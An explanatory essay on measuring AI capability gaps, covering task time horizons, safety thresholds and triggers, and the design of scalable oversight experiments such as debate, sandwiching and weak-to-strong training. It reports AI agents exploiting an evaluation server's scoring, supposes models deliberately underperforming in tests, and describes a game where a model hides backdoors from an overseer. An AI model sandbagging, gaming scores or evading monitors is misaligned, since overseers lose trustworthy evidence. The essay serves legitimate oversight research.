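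A model's horizon also depends on how familiar the human is with the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares models with people who have little context, such as a new employee or a remote contractor. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what someone who knows the project well does in a day. If a newcomer takes four times as long as an experienced colleague, that horizon is only two hours in the colleague's time, which is two doublings shorter. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified are for an engineer who already knows the code, so horizons based on them aren't directly comparable with METR's main series, even though both concern software.

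### What a lead in cybersecurity means

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) applies the same idea to cybersecurity, a domain with safety thresholds. It uses small, self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses. Experts completed more than a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and AISI used expert estimates for the rest. The paper reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

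In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software results at the same success rate.

Doubling times convert a lead in months into a difference in task length. If a field's horizon doubles every $T_2$ months, a lead of $L$ months means tasks that are $2^{L/T_2}$ times as long. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in cybersecurity was a lead of seven months, which means different things in different fields:

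| Domain | Doubling time | Effect of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests | 3 months | Tasks 5 times as long |
| Cybersecurity | 4.7 months | Tasks 2.8 times as long |
| Driving | 20 months | 1.3 times as long between failures |

The 90% interval for the seven-month lead ran from 3 to 13 months, so the factor for cybersecurity could range from 1.6 to 6.8. The conversion also combines Epoch AI's estimate of the lead with AISI's estimate of the doubling time, which come from different tests. With AISI's earlier doubling time of eight months, the central value would be 1.8 instead of 2.8.

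The measurements stop at about the task length where they would be most useful. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the units in which models read and write text). These results give only a lower bound on the horizon. AISI keeps the token limit partly because the success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

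METR's original suite had a similar shortage. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks, so a developer could noticeably move its model's position by improving on a few types of task. The long-term trend is more robust than any one model's position. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated models on a revised set of tasks, combined the results with the old estimates for the earliest models, and found the same doubling time of 196 days.

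Longer tasks would extend the scale but still leave out much of what makes real systems hard to attack. AISI warns that its results don't show how models would perform against defended systems. A model could therefore complete test tasks that would take an expert many working days and still fall short of a threshold for real attacks.

### Thresholds for one field

A policy threshold has no position on a scale until somebody decides what evidence would show that a model has reached it. Some thresholds are close to something already measured. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which has since been replaced, treated the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours as an early checkpoint for automated AI research. A model's time horizon is directly relevant to this checkpoint, but the difference between succeeding 50% and 80% of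 the time is 2.3 doublings of task length at METR's slope, which is more than the two doublings between two and eight hours.

Other thresholds are much harder to place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons, and each refers to a different group of people. The lower one applies if a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such weapons. The higher one applies if a model can replace the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind.

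A model that outscores both groups on a biology exam has not necessarily reached either threshold. The lower threshold depends on what people can do with the model's help, so testing for it requires comparing people who have access to the model with similar people who don't. The higher threshold covers an entire project, including practical steps that no exam tests. Exam scores are more useful for ruling out that a model has reached a threshold, since a model that lacks basic knowledge of a field is unlikely to replace its specialists.

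Each of these thresholds concerns one field, as does OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research differs because it includes a general measure. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold reached if "aggregate capabilities" progress at twice the expected rate and AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause. Anthropic's general index is one possible measure of that rate, but its figures around the release of Mythos Preview range from below to above a doubling, depending on where the company divides the periods.

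### Triggers based on general capability

Full tests of dangerous skills take time and need specialists, so developers may first use an easier measurement to decide whether a new model needs them. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic ran full tests when a model's *effective compute* had risen fourfold since the last full assessment. A model has four times the effective compute of its predecessor if it performs as well as the predecessor would have with four times as much training compute.

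Anthropic planned to track this on a weighted combination of datasets in relevant fields, such as coding and science. It was therefore narrower than a general index, but it could still hide a jump in one field. Suppose that four fields have equal weight and that the combined figure is their geometric mean. If one field improves as much as a 64-fold increase in compute would allow and the others don't change, the combined increase is

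$$(64 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1)^{1/4} \approx 2.8,$$

which is below four. The improvement in that field would have to reach 256-fold to trigger the tests by itself.

The policy also required a full assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could order one at any time. If none of these triggers applied, no further testing was necessary. The 2026 policy instead requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but sets no numerical threshold.

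A trigger based only on compute or general capability can miss a large difference in one field. For example, such a trigger could not have distinguished between O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models, which differed mainly in dual-use biology.

A domain test has the opposite weakness, because someone must think of the domain first. In 2025, Anthropic had no set threshold for cybersecurity and committed only to continuing assessments. It left persuasion out of its commitments because it thought the ability was not well enough understood. The 2026 table of thresholds still includes neither, even though cybersecurity was a main reason for restricting access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic could respond to the jump in cybersecurity ability because it was testing for it anyway. It might have missed a jump of the same size in a skill nobody was testing.

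### Combining the two tests

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, compares models on both general capability benchmarks and benchmarks specific to the risk in question. A developer can skip some requirements, including independent external evaluation, if its model is similar to or safer than a reference model that already counts as safe. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on both kinds of benchmark, and the developer must have no other reason to expect a materially greater risk.

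This made-up example compares such a rule with simpler ones. Ten fields have equal weight, biology is the only listed risk, and each model has changed in only the way described. The general trigger requires an average rise of 5 points, and the domain trigger requires a rise of 10 points in biology:

| Change since the reference model | General trigger | Domain trigger | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
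| Biology up 20 points | Missed (average +2) | Caught | Caught |
| Every field up 6 points | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Persuasion up 20 points, with a benchmark | Missed (average +2) | Missed | Caught |
| Persuasion up 20 points, with no benchmark | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The combined rule catches more because any higher score is enough to disqualify a model, so averaging can't hide a gain in one field. It will also often send harmless models for full testing. If two identical models took ten independent tests and no ties were possible, the chance that the second scored no higher on any of them would be about one in a thousand. The code reduces this problem by allowing a negligible margin of error and ignoring small gains that don't materially raise the risk. But it also calls for a safety margin for uncertainty, which makes it harder for a model to qualify.

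Comparing scores cannot reveal the change in the last row. The code partly covers such cases by requiring developers to consider new ways a model could cause harm. Its list of relevant abilities is also broad and explicitly incomplete, and includes persuasion, long-term planning and learning new tasks, the last of which Chollet considers central to intelligence.

The AI Act itself has a much cruder general trigger, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter warned that hundreds of models could exceed this threshold within a few years, although they had written the rules with about 5 to 15 developers in mind. They suggested exploring thresholds based on capability. A compute threshold can also miss a smaller model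 with specialised training, because it measures the amount of computing used and not what the model learned.

All of these comparisons also assume that models do their best in tests. A model that deliberately underperformed would appear on any scale to be further from its target than it was.

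## Which gap should an experiment on supervising stronger models control?

People who supervise a model need to notice its mistakes, which gets harder as the model pulls ahead of them. Research on *scalable oversight* looks for methods that would still work at that point. No current model is far ahead of human experts in every field, so researchers create a gap on purpose by choosing an overseer that is weaker in some respect. They have four main ways of doing this:

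| Design | Overseer | What the overseer lacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Non-experts | Knowledge or skill in one field | Domain |
| Hidden information | A person or model | A text that the other side can read | Information |
| Weaker judge | A less capable model | Ability across many fields | General |
| Weak-to-strong training | A small model that labels training data | Ability across many fields | General, scored on one task |

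An overseer can be far behind a model in general capability but level with it in domain-specific skill, or the reverse, so a supervision method that works in an experiment controlling one gap may fail in an experiment controlling the other.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The experimenter picks a task on which a model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check the result at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a more capable model, except that the experts can tell whether they were right.

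Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, carried out the first test. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an assistant of 52 billion parameters. One task used exam questions from MMLU. The other, QuALITY, used questions about a 5,000-word story, with a limit of five minutes per question. An answer key and published estimates took the place of live experts:

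| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (estimated) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, participants closed 18.2 of the 32.8 points between them and the experts on MMLU (55%), and 63% of the gap on QuALITY. These results are now mainly of historical interest. Because they count only four participants per task, they are better evidence that the design is workable than of how well people supervise models.

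The two tasks also created different gaps. Participants lacked knowledge on MMLU, but on QuALITY they lacked time, since reading the whole story would have taken 15 to 30 minutes. An assistant can close a gap in reading time by quickly finding the right passage, but this is weak evidence about people who couldn't follow the material however long they had.

A fifth participant on each task did much better than the others without help, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Both beat the model, so Bowman and colleagues left them out. This was reasonable because neither had a gap to study, but the gap depends heavily on who takes part. With the fifth person included, the unaided average on MMLU would have been 62.6%, only three points below the model.

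The gap in general capability probably ran in the opposite direction. Participants learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, so they were ahead of it in some of the skills they needed to check its answers. This helps explain how person and model together could beat either one alone. People supervising a model that was ahead of them in general capability would have fewer such skills. Even in this experiment, the model's help raised participants' confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy.

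Since then, models have overtaken experts on many exams, including the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Researchers who want to run a true sandwiching experiment now need tasks at which experts still outperform models. Otherwise they must rely on an answer key alone, as Carro and colleagues did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked people to judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a *consultancy*, where a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

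The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The researchers recruited people so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. If every judge had dropped their first answer and tossed a coin, accuracy would have risen to 50%, and that rise would be more than half of the gain. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about ten points, so 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. In a second group, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after people read a debate and before they discussed it with each other. This also suggests that debate helps, although the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

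### Hidden text and weaker judges

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a model as the judge. They can then create the gap either by hiding a text from the judge or by choosing a less capable judge. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did both in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In some tasks, the debaters could read and quote an article, and a tool verified the quotations, but the judge saw only the debate. In others there was no article, and the debaters and the judge had the same information.

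In the main experiments, the debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. This table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without the article:

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | No article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

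The last row separates the two kinds of gap. The judge was the same model as the debaters, so there was no general gap in either column. Debate helped when it could give the judge information from the article, and hurt when the judge already had all the information the debaters had.

Every judge did best when it read the article itself. A hidden-text experiment therefore measures how much of the text's information reaches the judge through a debate. This matters for an overseer who lacks access or time, but the experiment doesn't test whether a judge can follow reasoning beyond its own ability. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap in such experiments should come from differences in several capabilities, not only from missing information.

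A weaker judge comes closer to that aim. Gemma 7B, the weakest of the four, gained nothing from debate in either column, which suggests that a judge needs some minimum ability to use the arguments at all. The middle two judges showed a small benefit or none on the tasks without an article. All these models are now long out of date, but the results with newer ones are just as mixed. Carro and colleagues also tried models as judges of the debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5:

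| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant. The researchers used leaderboards to choose judges that were weaker than the debaters. But a judge that already gets 85 to 93% of the answers right can't be far behind the debaters on these questions, whatever its general score. There was a gap in general capability but only a small one in domain skill, so debate had little to add.

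When the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or false belief about each topic, accuracy before the debate fell to about 50%. Two of the five models then improved significantly, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%. So part of the contrast between people and models may come from their different starting points. But instructing a model is an odd way to create a gap, because a model told to believe something false may still know the right answer.

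*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes a more precise condition. Debate should help when the critic, the model arguing against an answer, is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This domain gap on one narrow task can exist without a general gap. In one of the paper's experiments, the same base model played critic and judge, and debate still beat consultancy by 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines performance on right and wrong answers. The original difference was larger, partly because instructions to be very sceptical made the judge worse at judging alone, which made debate look better. Changing a judge's prompt may therefore change the gap unintentionally.

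Researchers can also weaken a judge without replacing it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible answer to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. Extra rounds of debate helped this judge more than an unrestricted one. The method keeps the judge's knowledge the same and removes most of its reasoning, which makes the gap easier to interpret than the difference between two unrelated models. But a judge that keeps its knowledge and can barely reason is an unusual kind of weak overseer.

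Which method works better can depend on the size of the gap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. With the same two models and three levels of judge, the collaborative procedure beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but lost by 3.7% and 2.8% for the stronger ones. A study with only one judge would have missed this reversal. However, the result comes from a single pair of models. The researchers left out a second pair because the judges did not differ enough in ability.

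### The share of a gap recovered

A judge helps to decide which answers are right. In weak-to-strong training, the weaker side only supplies labels, and the question is whether a stronger model can learn to do better than the labels it was trained on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

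$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers scores 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A value of 0 means that the large model trained on the small model's labels did no better than the small model, and 1 means that it did as well as the large model trained on correct answers.

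The denominator is a domain gap, because it compares the two models on a single task. The experimenter sets it only indirectly, by choosing models of different sizes. Burns and colleagues used models whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude, and the results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Typical PGR | As the large model grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (22 datasets) | Above 0.2, often above 0.5 for the largest models | Rises |
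| Chess puzzles | From near 0 to above 0.4 | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1 | Stays low |

A larger general gap therefore went with better recovery on language tasks but worse recovery in chess. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model trained on ordinary text often already has the relevant ability, so training on the labels only has to bring it out. If so, the result depends on what the strong model knows about the task and how easily it can copy the supervisor's mistakes, and the general gap is a poor guide to either.

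As with debate, the best method depended on the size of the gap. One method rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. When the models were closer in size, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

These experiments are probably easier than the problem they stand for. The large models were trained on a great deal of text by competent people, which included examples of performance at the level the researchers wanted to bring out. A model far beyond human ability would have no such examples at its own level. Measuring the ceiling also requires correct answers, which nobody would have for tasks beyond human ability.

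A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the weak model and the training objective are the main limits on recovery, and that too much training makes the strong model copy its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues had seen this in practice. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the model had gone through the data once.

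Papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still use the formula, but a high value can mean little outside the experiment. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving the training method for a pair of small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain disappeared in production. The agents could submit their attempts to an evaluation server, and Anthropic reports that they sometimes exploited the scoring in unexpected ways. The 0.97 shows that they nearly closed one task gap between two particular models, but not that they had found a way for weak models to supervise strong ones.

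### Oversight in several steps

If small gaps are easier to supervise across than large ones, crossing a large gap in stages may help. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight* and use both gaps to calculate its chance of success.

Write $G$ for the general gap between the first overseer and the final target, and $D$ for the domain gap, meaning the target's rating at evading oversight minus the first overseer's rating at overseeing. Suppose there are $n$ equal steps and that each point of general capability adds one point to a model's rating in either role (a slope of 1 on both curves). At every step, the overseer is behind by

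$$D - G + \frac{G}{n}$$

rating points. To see why, start with the target, which leads the first overseer by $D$. Replace it with a model that is only as capable in general as the overseer. This model is $G$ general points weaker, so its lead is $D - G$. The model the overseer actually faces is one step stronger than that, which adds $G/n$. Both sides then improve at the same rate, so the difference stays the same at later steps. Since every step has to succeed, the overall chance is

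$$P = \left(1 + 10^{(D - G + G/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

Some values:

| General gap $G$ | Domain gap $D$ | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 400 | 400 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 800 | 0 | 50% | 83% | 88% |
| 800 | 400 | 9% | 25% | 33% |

In the first row, the overseer has a 400-point advantage over a model of its own general capability. A single step of 400 points leaves an even contest. Splitting that step into two leaves the overseer a 200-point advantage at each, so it wins each contest 76% of the time and both 58% of the time. With four steps it wins each contest 85% of the time, but its chance of winning all four is below 58%.

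In the second row, the overseer has no advantage over a model of its own general capability. Halving the step raises its chance of winning from 9% to 24%, but it must then win twice, and the chance of that is only 6%. Using two steps is worthwhile only if the chance of winning each one is above the square root of the one-step chance, and the square root of 9% is 30%.

Oversight is easier in the third row than in the first, even though the general gap $G$ is twice as large, because the game is more favourable to the overseer. $D$ stays at 0 only because the overseer's advantage over a target of equal general capability rises from 400 points to 800. Engels and colleagues call the apparent benefit of a larger general gap counter-intuitive. If the game stays the same, a target that is 400 general points stronger also has a rating 400 points higher. In the last row, this reduces the best chance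 to 33%, from 58% with the weaker target. The last two rows would look the same in a report that gave only the general gap.

For real games, Engels and colleagues replaced the slopes of 1 with the slopes they measured and chose the best number of steps. At a general gap of 400, they estimate success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia and 10.0% for Backdoor Code, in which the overseer looks for hidden changes to a program.

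Debate looks much safer than the other games partly because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. If the 51.7% came from one step, it would be barely better than guessing, though guessing would succeed only 25% of the time over two steps. The Elo formula also fits debate poorly, since it allows the overseer's chance of success to fall towards zero as the gap grows, even though a judge with two options can always be right about half the time by guessing.

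In Backdoor Code, the domain gap partly measures ordinary programming skill rather than deception. The overseen model also lost if its changed program didn't work as required. More capable models won more often because more of their programs worked, and overseers were no worse at catching those that did.

All of these estimates go beyond the data, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points. Dividing the gap into steps only partly solves this. A 200-point step is within the range of gaps tested, but two such steps up from even the weakest model, rated 1103, would reach 1503, where nobody had measured any model's skill at these games.

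The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. In the first row of the table, two steps beat one because the second has the same 76% chance as the first. If the newly approved model is a less reliable overseer than its rating suggests, and succeeds only 60% of the time, the overall chance falls to 46%, which is worse than a single step. Engels and colleagues did not run any chains, so their games provide no evidence about how often this happens.

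Burns and colleagues ran a chain, though for training rather than oversight games. They used a small chess model to label data for a larger one, which then labeled data for the next, through two intermediate sizes. This recovered more of the gap than training the largest model directly on the smallest one's labels. In early tests, the same procedure helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences. This makes sense because chess was the task where recovery was much better across small gaps than large ones. Intermediate steps help when smaller gaps are much easier to cross, and an experimenter can check this before building a chain.

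### What to report about both gaps

An experimenter who can control only one gap should control the domain gap, measured on the same questions the overseer will judge. In the experiments with hidden text and with critics, what the judge lacked on the specific task predicted the benefit of debate better than its general capability did. The experimenter should still report the general gap, because a judge like Gemma 7B may be too weak to use the arguments at all.

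A single summary figure can hide the difference. These two made-up experiments have the same general gap and recover the same share of the domain gap:

| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| General gap (ECI points) | 10 | 10 |
| Judge alone | 60% | 85% |
| Overseen model alone | 90% | 87% |
| Judge after debate | 75% | 86% |
| Share of gap recovered | 50% | 50% |

Experiment A found a large effect, but in experiment B debate changed one answer in a hundred. With 200 questions, the margin of error on an accuracy of 86% is about five points, so the true share of the gap that debate closed could be zero or well above 100%. Reports should give all three accuracies with their uncertainty, along with the score from guessing.

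Average accuracy isn't enough either, because when the domain gap is large, a judge can score well by always agreeing with the stronger model. When Kenton and colleagues let the stronger model choose its own side on the tasks without an article, it chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge that always agreed would have scored 84% without catching any mistakes. They therefore also reported accuracy on just the questions the stronger model got wrong. Judges caught many more of these errors in a debate than in a consultancy, but debate also led them to make more mistakes when the stronger model was right.

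To describe the general gap, a report should name the index, its date and both models' scores, since "weaker on leaderboards" can mean a gap of almost any size. It should also describe every other handicap, such as a hidden text, a time limit, a ban on reasoning or a sceptical prompt. If the overseers are people, the report should explain how the experimenter chose them and whom the analysis left out.

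The best experiments would vary one gap and hold the other fixed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models differ in knowledge of dual-use biology but hardly at all in general capability. Larger models made the same way could judge the same biology debates, and any difference in their accuracy gains would come mostly from the domain gap. To vary the general gap instead, an experimenter could choose judges that answer the test questions equally well on their own but have different general capability scores. To test oversight in several steps, the experimenter would also have to run at least one whole chain and report how often the second step succeeds when the first has succeeded.
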